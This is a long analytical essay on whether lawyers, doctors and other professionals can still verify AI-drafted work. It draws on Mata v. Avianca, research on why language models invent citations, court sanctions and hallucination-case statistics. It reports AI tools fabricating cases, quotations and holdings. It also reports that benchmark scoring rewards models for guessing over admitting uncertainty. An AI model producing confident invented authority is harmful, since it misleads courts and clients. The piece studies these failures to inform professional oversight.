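# Whether professionals retain the expertise to verify AI-generated work in law and other licensed fields

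## What checking machine-written professional work requires

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and other licensed professionals sign documents that they are personally responsible for under the law. AI systems now draft a growing share of those documents, and the drafts contain errors that look much like correct work. A signature protects the client, the patient or the court only if the signer knows enough to find such errors. That protection therefore depends on whether professionals still have this knowledge, and whether they will keep it once machines do most of the drafting. Much of the evidence comes from law, because judges publish their reasons when a filing goes wrong.

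### Mata v. Avianca

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, District Judge Castel penalised two New York lawyers and their firm for citing court decisions that did not exist. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, so Mata's side had to show that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

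Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, and his firm's database subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point and then to supply cases, and it produced names, references and excerpts. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases.

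Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. Castel also searched, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Before answering the order, and possibly before the March filing, Schwartz looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it; his testimony leaves the timing unclear. The lawyers sent the court ChatGPT's excerpts anyway. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The text opens with a wrongful-death claim, then switches to the complaint of a passenger who was denied boarding.

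The lawyers admitted what had happened only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. Many courts have dealt with similar filings since, and in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

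### Why a language model invents citations

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that this training leads to false statements even when every statement in the training text is true. (Most of the group worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.) Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the text. A stranger's birthday follows no such pattern, so if it never appears in the training text, the model can't work it out from the rest, even though it has learned what a birthday looks like.

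A case citation combines a common form with arbitrary details. The form is nearly always the same: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Which numbers go with which names is arbitrary, and for an obscure case that information rarely appears. We would therefore expect a model to get the form right and the content wrong, and the *Varghese* citation fits that description fairly well.

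The proof works by treating the model as a classifier. Take a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let *m* be the share of the mixture that this rule misclassifies, and *g* the share of falsehoods in what the model itself generates. Then

g ≥ 2m − v/e − δ

where *v* and *e* are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text. For birthdays v/e is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after the first stage of training. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones. In a simplified setting the rate of invention is at least roughly the share of facts that appear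 exactly once in the training text: if a fifth of the birthdays do, expect inventions on at least a fifth of them.

That bound applies to a model right after its initial training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors, but they mostly judge the result on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On one factual quiz, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer many more. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found the same tendency to guess in a legal setting. Demir took passages that cite a case, removed the correct holding (the point of law the court decided) from a list of options, and added "none of these". All ten models tested still chose a wrong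 holding in a substantial share of cases.

Legal publishers have responded with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database of real documents and the model writes its answer from the passages found. This reduces the number of invented cases. But the Californian appellate lawyer Ehrlich (2026) points out in *How AI introduces errors into your documents* that the database limits which cases the model can cite, but not what it writes about them. The search can return the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the resulting shift in errors from invented authorities to real documents that are out of date or incomplete for the purpose.

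Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on European data-protection law and Luxembourg civil law, and all eight produced some answers with unsupported claims. In the hand-written question set, the systems did badly on questions built on a false premise. Schwartz's prompts arguably had the same flaw, since they assumed that courts had paused the filing deadline because of an airline's bankruptcy.

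### Five kinds of citation error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors in real court filings into five kinds. They constructed the page-number example below; the others come from 2025 filings.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A database search |
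| Name and reference that do not match | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, a Pennsylvania case, with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from New York | A database search, if the checker compares the names |
| Wrong page | A citation to page 514 of an opinion becomes one to page 511 | Opening the opinion in a version that shows the printed page numbers |
| Altered quotation | A plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves"; the quotation is not in the decision | Comparing the quotation with the opinion word for word |
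| Real case misrepresented | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must show about the exact words of a defamatory statement; the opinion does not address the point | Reading the opinion and knowing the law well enough to judge it |

The checks further down the table are harder and require different kinds of work. Anyone with access to a good database can look up a case name, but failing to find it doesn't prove the case is fake, because free collections have gaps. Schwartz gave similar explanations for his own failed search, testifying that he thought "Maybe it's unpublished" or "Maybe access is difficult to get." Page numbers can be hard to check because, as Liu and colleagues note, only the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis carry them for many cases. Comparing quotations with the source takes more patience than legal knowledge, and software can do part of it.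 Westlaw's QuickCheck flags quotations that differ from the source, though Ehrlich says it checks only words inside quotation marks.

A brief can also misrepresent a real case. In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, counsel used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the other side pointed out false citations and quotations. Counsel filed a corrected version and insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported the argument. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) observed that the correction had removed quotation marks but kept the faulty statements of law. The brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that fiduciaries (people who manage affairs on others' behalf) usually have a financial stake aligned with the business they serve, but *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

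That citation would pass a lookup and might pass a skim, since both the brief and the case deal with fiduciaries and their money. To reject it, someone has to read the opinion, separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing, and see that the brief's claim doesn't match the decision. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes the general point that a link to a genuine source can make an answer look grounded, even though checking whether it is takes substantial legal analysis.

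Reading the draft more closely also helps little. Ehrlich distinguishes proofreading by recognition, where the reader looks for things that seem wrong, from proofreading by verification, where the reader opens the source. Recognition used to serve lawyers well because they had found and copied out the quotations themselves, but nobody has done that for a machine's draft. Ehrlich also argues that expertise can hurt, because experts readily accept fluent legal language as correct. That is one practitioner's observation, and *Mata* offers some evidence against it, since Castel thought the opening passages of *Varghese* alone would have shown any reader that it was fake. Ehrlich's argument would presumably be stronger for better-written fakes.

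### The duty behind the signature

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Mata*, Judge Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. A lawyer can also breach the rule after filing, by continuing to rely on a paper after learning that it is wrong. Much of what went wrong in *Mata* happened at this later stage.

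Lawyers have always delegated research, and Castel began his opinion by saying that good lawyers properly use junior colleagues, students and databases. But the lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for the inquiry behind it. LoDuca was sanctioned even though he had relied on a colleague of more than twenty-five years. In the Delaware case, counsel pointed to a paralegal's review, and Will replied that the duty is "nondelegable" and that neither a paralegal nor an AI program can discharge it. In February 2026, the federal court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers on one side had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority.

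Rule 11's certificate binds people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, but lawyers must also follow rules of professional conduct, which a disciplinary body enforces. New York's rules, for example, forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. A licence is also evidence of training, which is why a lawyer is expected to manage the hardest check in the table when a layperson might not.

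Other professions have similar rules. In a negligence claim over a report or prescription, courts generally judge the doctor who signed it by the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, even if software produced the draft. International auditing standards make the partner who leads an audit responsible for its quality, and require that partner to be satisfied that the evidence is sufficient before signing.

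Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry. Castel noted from earlier decisions that merely incorrect statements of law do not breach the rule, so a lawyer who reads a case with reasonable care but misjudges it has probably complied. That compliance does not help the client. A rule about inquiry is much less effective when lawyers check the work but cannot recognize its errors than when they do not check it at all.

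### Three ways a check can fail

LoDuca did not open any of the cases or ask Schwartz about the research, and he later signed an affidavit he had never seen in draft. Castel treated this complete lack of inquiry as evidence of bad faith, whereas a poor inquiry might have been only unreasonable.

A person can also check the work and still miss an error, as Ehrlich nearly did. One of his briefs cited the same case three times, and he had verified what the brief said about the holding. The third citation included a short quotation that summarized the holding accurately but that the model had made up. He passed over it at first because he considered the case already verified, and he caught it only because he decided to look again just before handing the brief on.

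Or the person may lack the knowledge to check. Schwartz's own side told the court that he was researching a federal bankruptcy question "with which he was completely unfamiliar". He testified that he took "F.3d", the abbreviation for the third series of the Federal Reporter, to mean "federal district, third department", though Castel did not believe him. If he had read real cases on bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention, he might still not have known whether they helped his client.

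Three terms from research on automation and training describe how people come to fail in these ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead people to skip a check, or to run one and discount the result. The other two terms concern missing knowledge, and Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define both in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, as when a trainee gives AI the tasks that used to teach that skill.

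Schwartz's own account describes a clear case of automation bias. He had a failed search, an opponent's brief and a court order in front of him, but says he still could not imagine that ChatGPT had made up the cases. Castel rejected that account and found that Schwartz had consciously avoided the truth, which can produce the same false citations as misplaced trust.

A false citation in a filing is consistent with any of the three failures, so establishing that nobody checked requires a record of the process. Will's order in the Delaware case shows what that record would contain. She demanded a timeline of the AI tool's use, the instructions to the paralegal, and the databases consulted. She also demanded to know whether any lawyer had verified the cited text and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final brief. Database logs could provide some of this information without relying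 on anyone's memory.

If the record shows that a lawyer opened the right opinion but the error remained, simple neglect does not explain it. An experiment can establish this better than a court can. The researcher plants known errors in a document, records which sources each participant opens, and counts how many errors participants find when they have opened the relevant source.

Testing for missing knowledge requires a different method. The person is given a court opinion and the sentence that cites it, with ample time and no AI suggestion, and is asked whether the opinion supports the sentence. Someone who answers correctly but has let similar errors through at work had the knowledge and did not use it. Someone who keeps answering wrongly, on questions where experts agree, lacks the knowledge. A low score alone does not establish whether AI caused the gap. Schwartz, for example, might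 well have failed a test on federal bankruptcy law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Evidence of deskilling would be a drop from the same person's earlier score. To show never-skilling, researchers would need to find that newcomers trained with AI score lower than people who reached the same stage without it, and rule out other changes in their training as the cause.

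## The argument that checking skill will decline, and the replies

Before-and-after scores of that kind are rare, so most predictions that professionals will lose the ability to check rest on an argument instead. It has four premises:

1. People acquire professional judgment by doing the work, and keep it by continuing to do the work.
2. AI is taking over much of the work.
3. Checking a machine's draft takes the same judgment as producing one.
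4. The law still holds the professional responsible for the draft.

If the first three premises are true, professionals become less able to check AI-generated work, and the fourth means they must still sign for work whose errors they can no longer find. Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise, that the duty to check remains. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 to verify AI output with effort in proportion to the task, and that under New York's court rules, anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that they reviewed it. The other premises are more open to doubt.

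### Bainbridge's control rooms

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits long before ChatGPT. Engineers had automated these systems because computers could run them better than people, but they kept an operator to watch the computer and take over if it failed. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that this leaves the operator with the hardest part of the old job and takes away the practice needed to do it. The operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than average at that moment but has probably had less practice.

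She wrote about both manual skill and knowledge. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice makes it swing around the target. People also recall what they use often, and the knowledge needed to deal with an unusual fault "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Operators who learn it only in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she noted a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The former manual operators face deskilling and the later generations never-skilling, though she used neither term in that sense.

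Watching a machine that rarely fails is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (A lawyer could presumably tick the boxes on a citation checklist in the same way.)

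A plant operator in a control room may have seconds to act, whereas a lawyer often has days, and the court opinion doesn't change while she reads it. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". So I expect her points about fast reactions to apply poorly to law, and her points about knowledge to apply fairly well, since a lawyer with a week still has to know what to look for.

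### The argument applied to lawyers

Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, gives the fullest recent version of the argument for law. Junior lawyers learn by writing drafts and revising them after a senior colleague has heavily corrected them. Cline, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that someone who has written forty motions to dismiss has learned things that reading forty good ones would not teach. Lawyers who follow citations from case to case also learn which decisions conflict and which arguments a particular judge might accept, and they miss this when an AI tool gives them three cases and a summary. Losing motions they expected to win teaches lawyers how strong their arguments are, and Cline worries that tidy, confidently worded AI drafts will hide how uncertain those arguments are.

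Cline calls the result a "bootstrapping problem," because reviewing a document well requires the expertise that drafting used to build. An experienced lawyer notices that a memo has left out a controlling case because she once made that mistake and somebody corrected her. Cline also notes, from an experiment with GPT-4, that AI improves the work of the weakest law students most, so poor learning may be hard to see from outside.

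Cline goes further and writes that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft at all. The support for this is thin. Cline cites a 2006 paper by Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, as evidence for the value of unguided effort, but it argues nearly the opposite, that beginners learn more from direct instruction and worked examples than from exploring by themselves. If so, a good draft with a good explanation might teach a junior lawyer quite a lot. The premise that judgment comes from doing the work is probably true of the later stages of training, but less clearly so of the beginning.

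People in other fields report similar worries. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 cancer-care staff whose hospital had introduced software that drafts radiation plans. Planning became 15% faster, but one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and "I approve too quickly." Only the first remark describes a loss of skill, since people whose skill is intact can also approve work too quickly.

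Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It described a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that relying on Claude may erode. One engineer worried more about this than about losing the ability to do the tasks alone. In law, Artificial Lawyer's *Broken Ladder* (2026) warns that junior lawyers may never develop the intuition they need to spot a hallucination. These are all reports of what people feel or fear, not measurements of skill.

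### The price of checking

A lawyer who has kept every skill may still not use it, because checking takes time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to check its output by hand grows correspondingly, so that the net value of AI to lawyers is "often negligible". In its simplest form,

net value = time saved in producing the work − time spent checking it

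Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer six hours on a brief with thirty citations, and reading each cited passage properly takes ten minutes. Checking all thirty takes five hours, so the lawyer saves only one hour overall, while checking just ten saves more than four. The lawyer therefore has a strong reason to skip most of the checks, especially if the client is pressing for lower bills. Leigh Vickery of the company Level Legal notes in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that the burden of checking is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

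A critic in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw replied in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that checking was always the lawyer's job. Who is right depends on how the lawyer used to spend the six hours. If she spent five of them reading the cases, she still has to read them, and AI has saved her one hour. If she spent all six on structure and wording and read the cases separately, AI has saved her all six. The critic fairly objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data, but the critic's own example of a draft at "say 60% quality" is also a guess. A reader added that a lawyer may need a long time to be sure that an invented case does not exist, a problem older methods did not have.

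Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a shorter piece for general readers, he explains that as we trust AI more, its mistakes do more harm to clients and checking becomes more important. That is a good reason to think checking will continue to take a lot of work, but I don't see why that work would increase in proportion to the time saved.

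*Counting the Bandages* (2026) treats the decision to check as a calculation. Its test case is a short financial brief on three companies. Looking up one line takes 3 minutes, checking the whole brief takes 27, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). The paper tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though not in the pattern the theory predicted.

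The calculation assumes that checking finds every error. If the checker catches only a share *d* of errors, the break-even rate becomes 4.5% divided by *d*, which is about 5.6% for someone who catches 80% of errors and 22.5% for someone who catches 20%. Losing skill therefore makes checking less worthwhile, which gives people a reason to check less, and they then get less practice. Better AI also gives them a reason to check less, because its error rate is more likely to fall below the break-even rate. The duty to check does not depend on the error rate, so a lawyer's signature still certifies a review when that rate is 3%.

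### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A completed sudoku takes a minute to verify, however long it took to fill in. If legal work were like this, a lawyer could lose much of her drafting skill and still check drafts well. Some engineers at Anthropic choose tasks for Claude that are easier to check than to do, and one praised it for work "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

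*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a legal AI system in which a language model would suggest arguments and a program would test them against law written in a formal language. Only arguments that passed would reach the user. Mathematicians already use AI this way with programs that check proofs. But someone must first translate the statute and the facts into the formal language, and a program can't check whether they have translated a vague word such as "reasonable" well. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj doubts more generally that automated checking removes the burden of verification, because the checking systems may have the same weaknesses as the systems they check.

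For citations, the reply is right about invented cases and altered quotations. It is much weaker for a misrepresented case such as *Perconti*, because the checker must read the opinion much as the drafter should have. Omissions are even harder to catch. If a draft leaves out the one decision that defeats its argument, none of its citations will lead the checker to that decision. She must either know it already or redo the research, which amounts to producing the work herself.

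Translators have worked with machine output for longer than lawyers have. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how translators came to spend much of their time correcting machine translations instead of writing their own. Clients pay less for correction, although repairing a fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch. Rajpal is mainly concerned with freelancers, who learn through paid work and so lose that training when they are no longer hired to translate from scratch. Law firms could in principle pay for such training separately.

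### What earlier tools did to skill

Critics of new tools have often predicted a loss of skill that did not happen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. A third, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people with cognitive impairment may use less technology. However, people who habitually navigate by GPS have worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years.

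Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be different because a language model does the composing, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation and left people to compose their own thoughts. They describe this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

Programming is a closer comparison, because most programmers stopped managing computer memory by hand when newer languages began to do it for them. Several engineers at Anthropic see AI as the next change of that kind. One accepted that his or her skills were fading but expected that they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another observed that the earlier change left most engineers without a deep understanding of how memory works.

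I think the comparison with calculators is weaker than it looks. Calculators are almost never wrong, and few people who use one have to certify its long division. Losing a skill is safe if we no longer need it to catch the tool's errors. The Texas Lawbook argues that we should mind if the people who edit legal documents have seldom written one without AI, even though nobody minds being unable to make shoes by hand. Calculators would be a reassuring precedent for law if legal AI became so reliable that courts stopped asking lawyers to check it.

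### Whether AI can train its own checkers

AI can also explain things at any hour and as often as someone asks, but using it may reduce what people learn from a task. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with a programming library they did not know, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

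How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four who handed it the whole task averaged 39%, seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the stronger engineers may have asked better questions. Even the seven who asked conceptual questions did no better than the average engineer without AI. The trial suggests that people can learn while using AI, but that many won't if they are trying to finish quickly.

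Some legal commentators want to teach checking directly. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, foresees an "apprenticeship in verification and judgment", and an article from Bloomberg Government recommends simulations and reviews in which junior lawyers must explain their assumptions. The article also says that the old system was never ideal. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

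So professionals can keep the ability to check AI's work if someone pays to maintain it. Cline doubts that law firms will, because they adopt AI largely to cut junior lawyers' hours. Firms that save money by using AI for research would have to spend some of it on having juniors do research that no client needs.

### Fewer errors, and rarer ones

The simplest reply is that better models make fewer mistakes, so it matters less if people become worse at finding them. But people also become worse at finding mistakes when mistakes are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in simulated baggage screening, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect is persistent and that trained radiologists and airport officers are also susceptible.

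Adding more checkers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people labelling data. In one part of the study, the target appeared in 10% of items, and the average participant missed more than half of the targets. Pooling more people's judgments did not reduce these misses, because most of the group were wrong in the same direction.

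*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this research to AI and concludes that accurate output can cost more to verify than inaccurate output. It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. The predictions are reasonable, but looking for a knife in an X-ray image is not much like doing a full cite check. A lawyer who opens every source has a definite task each time, whether or not errors are common. The effect should be stronger for a lawyer who skims the draft and waits for something to look wrong.

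*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gives a hint that people may check less as AI improves. Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had come across none. Perhaps people learn to check from bad experiences, in which case fewer people will learn to as AI improves. Or perhaps students who check more find more fabrications.

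### A model of the errors that escape

A small model helps to show how these arguments fit together. Let *p* be the share of an AI's citations that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that the checker catches. Then

share of citations with errors that escape = p(1 − d)

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | AI's error rate *p* | Share caught *d* | Errors that escape |
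|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, strong checker | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Better AI, weak checker | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Better AI on an unusual case, weak checker | 10% | 20% | 8% |

On ordinary work the client is slightly better off with the better AI, even though the checker has lost three quarters of her ability to catch errors. Even if she stopped checking entirely, only 2% of citations would be wrong, the same as before. I find the most convincing answer to the deskilling argument is that AI can make up for any loss of skill if it improves enough.

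But the AI has to improve on every kind of case. On unusual cases, where the AI is still wrong 10% of the time, the strong checker let 2% through and the weak one lets 8% through. Recent changes in the law are a likely source of such cases. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three chatbots with sixty questions on Indian contract law, which had been amended. The rate of confident wrong answers ranged from 6.7% for ChatGPT to 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied the old rule while rating its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

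If enough of the work is unusual, the average gets worse as well. Let *r* be the share of citations that come from unusual cases. With the better AI and the weak checker, the rate of errors that escape is 1.6% + 6.4% × *r*, which exceeds the old 2% once *r* is above one in sixteen. When *r* is exactly one in sixteen, the AI's overall error rate has fallen from 10% to 2.5%, but as many errors reach clients as before. A firm that looked only at the AI's average accuracy would expect a large improvement.

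The total number of errors also depends on the volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications because of AI, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the table, the better AI's advantage on ordinary work disappears if lawyers file more than 1.25 times as many citations as before.

The model treats *d* as one number, but a checker can miss an error either by not opening the source or by opening it and not recognising the error. If she opens the source for 25% of the errors and recognises 80% of those, *d* is 20%. It is also 20% if she opens every source and recognises 20% of the errors. A rule that made her open every source would raise *d* to 80% in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

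We also don't know that *d* was ever as high as 80%. The critic at Slaw claims that litigators have long copied citations from old documents and relied on summaries without reading the judgments. The reader who replied had never seen this in more than thirty years of practice. If the critic is right, lawyers have less checking ability to lose than a *d* of 80% implies.

To replace the invented figures, we would need the AI's error rates on routine and unusual work, and the share of work that is unusual. We would also need to know how often people open the sources, how many errors they recognise when they do, and whether either figure falls as errors become rarer. Tests and experiments can supply most of this. The change in a person's skill over years of using AI is harder to measure, and the best-known attempt, a study of doctors performing colonoscopies, is disputed. AI researchers have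 mostly not studied this question. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports that a search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences found none on deskilling.

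## Court records of lawyers who filed fabricated citations

Judges around the world have written more than two thousand decisions about filings that contain AI errors. These decisions are the largest record of real failures to check a machine's work. Nearly every count of them comes from one downloadable public list maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist at the business school HEC Paris.

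### Charlotin's database

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. It leaves out bare allegations by an opponent and fake citations that no one has connected with AI. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but no one confirmed it, and he describes this as a judgment call.

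The earliest entries predate *Mata v. Avianca* and show that an entry need not involve a fake citation, a lawyer or a sanction. In April 2023 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In May 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia noted that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with ChatGPT's help. It dismissed his appeal but imposed no penalty.

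The list grew slowly until 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an early total of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. Charlotin's list had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. Later in October, Demir put the total at 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, over 200 more than the early total of 712. Some of the additional decisions were probably from late 2025, and others older ones that reached Charlotin late. The count for recent months will probably rise in the same way.

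About two thirds of the entries come from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries, including 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 460.

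Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had downloaded the same list a year earlier for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, and her figures allow a rough comparison with Vaquill's.

| US entries | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | Vaquill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 160 | 885 |
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Lawyers' share of the two groups | 42% | 40% |
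| Lawyer entries that name the AI tool | 34 | 117 |
| Of those, entries that mention ChatGPT | 18 | about 57 |

Cases involving lawyers and cases involving self-represented litigants both grew more than fivefold in a year, at about the same rate. Self-represented litigants have no professional skill to lose. Wider use of AI and closer attention from courts would raise both numbers, and could explain the increase among lawyers without any loss of skill, though some loss could also have contributed.

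The two groups also fail for different reasons. Liu and colleagues call self-represented litigants the people least equipped to detect a hallucinated citation, because they can't access the commercial databases and often don't know that AI invents cases. Lawyers can usually look the case up.

### Fake cases and misrepresented ones

According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. That is a large share for the error that takes the most legal knowledge to catch. Lawyers and litigants might seem to be failing at this hard check nearly as often as at the easy one, confirming that the authority exists.

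Charlotin's individual entries suggest that parties who misrepresent a case or rule usually cite invented sources too. He lists what each court found, and fifty of his entries are dated 19 to 29 May 2026. In 28 of those, the court found that someone had misrepresented a case or rule. In 26 of the 28, the same party had also cited a case, rule or other source that did not exist. The other two filings cited no invented source, though one contained false quotations.

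Perhaps people who skip the cite check let through every kind of error. But judges may also find misrepresented cases mainly because a fake one has already made them suspicious. A brief that cites only real cases but misrepresents two of them gives no such warning, and if someone notices, the mistake looks like an ordinary bad argument. If so, the 933 would be a large undercount of misrepresented authority. Fifty entries from eleven days can't show which explanation matters more.

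The consequences in the same fifty entries were often mild. Thirty entries involved self-represented litigants and twenty involved lawyers. The most common recorded outcome was a warning, and only five entries listed a sum of money. The largest sum was in an Oklahoma divorce case, where a lawyer faced $22,749 in costs and penalties, a referral to the bar and a compulsory audit of the firm's knowledge base. Some of the other entries were orders to explain, which may have led to penalties later.

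### Firm size, field and tool

Pfefferkorn read the court orders in 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the firm of each lawyer involved. Of the 129 firms and government offices she counted, half were lawyers practising alone, another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters, such as bankruptcies, that don't divide into plaintiff and defendant.

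Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers. To say that they err more often, we would need their share of all court filings, and preferably of filings drafted with AI. Lawyers in small firms do have reasons to check less. A lawyer alone has no colleague to run the cite check and may have a cheaper database subscription, as Schwartz's firm did. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, unreliable co-counsel and family obligations. The number of small firms may also explain the excess of plaintiffs' lawyers, if small firms do more of that work.

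Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and one of them appeared in four within thirty days.

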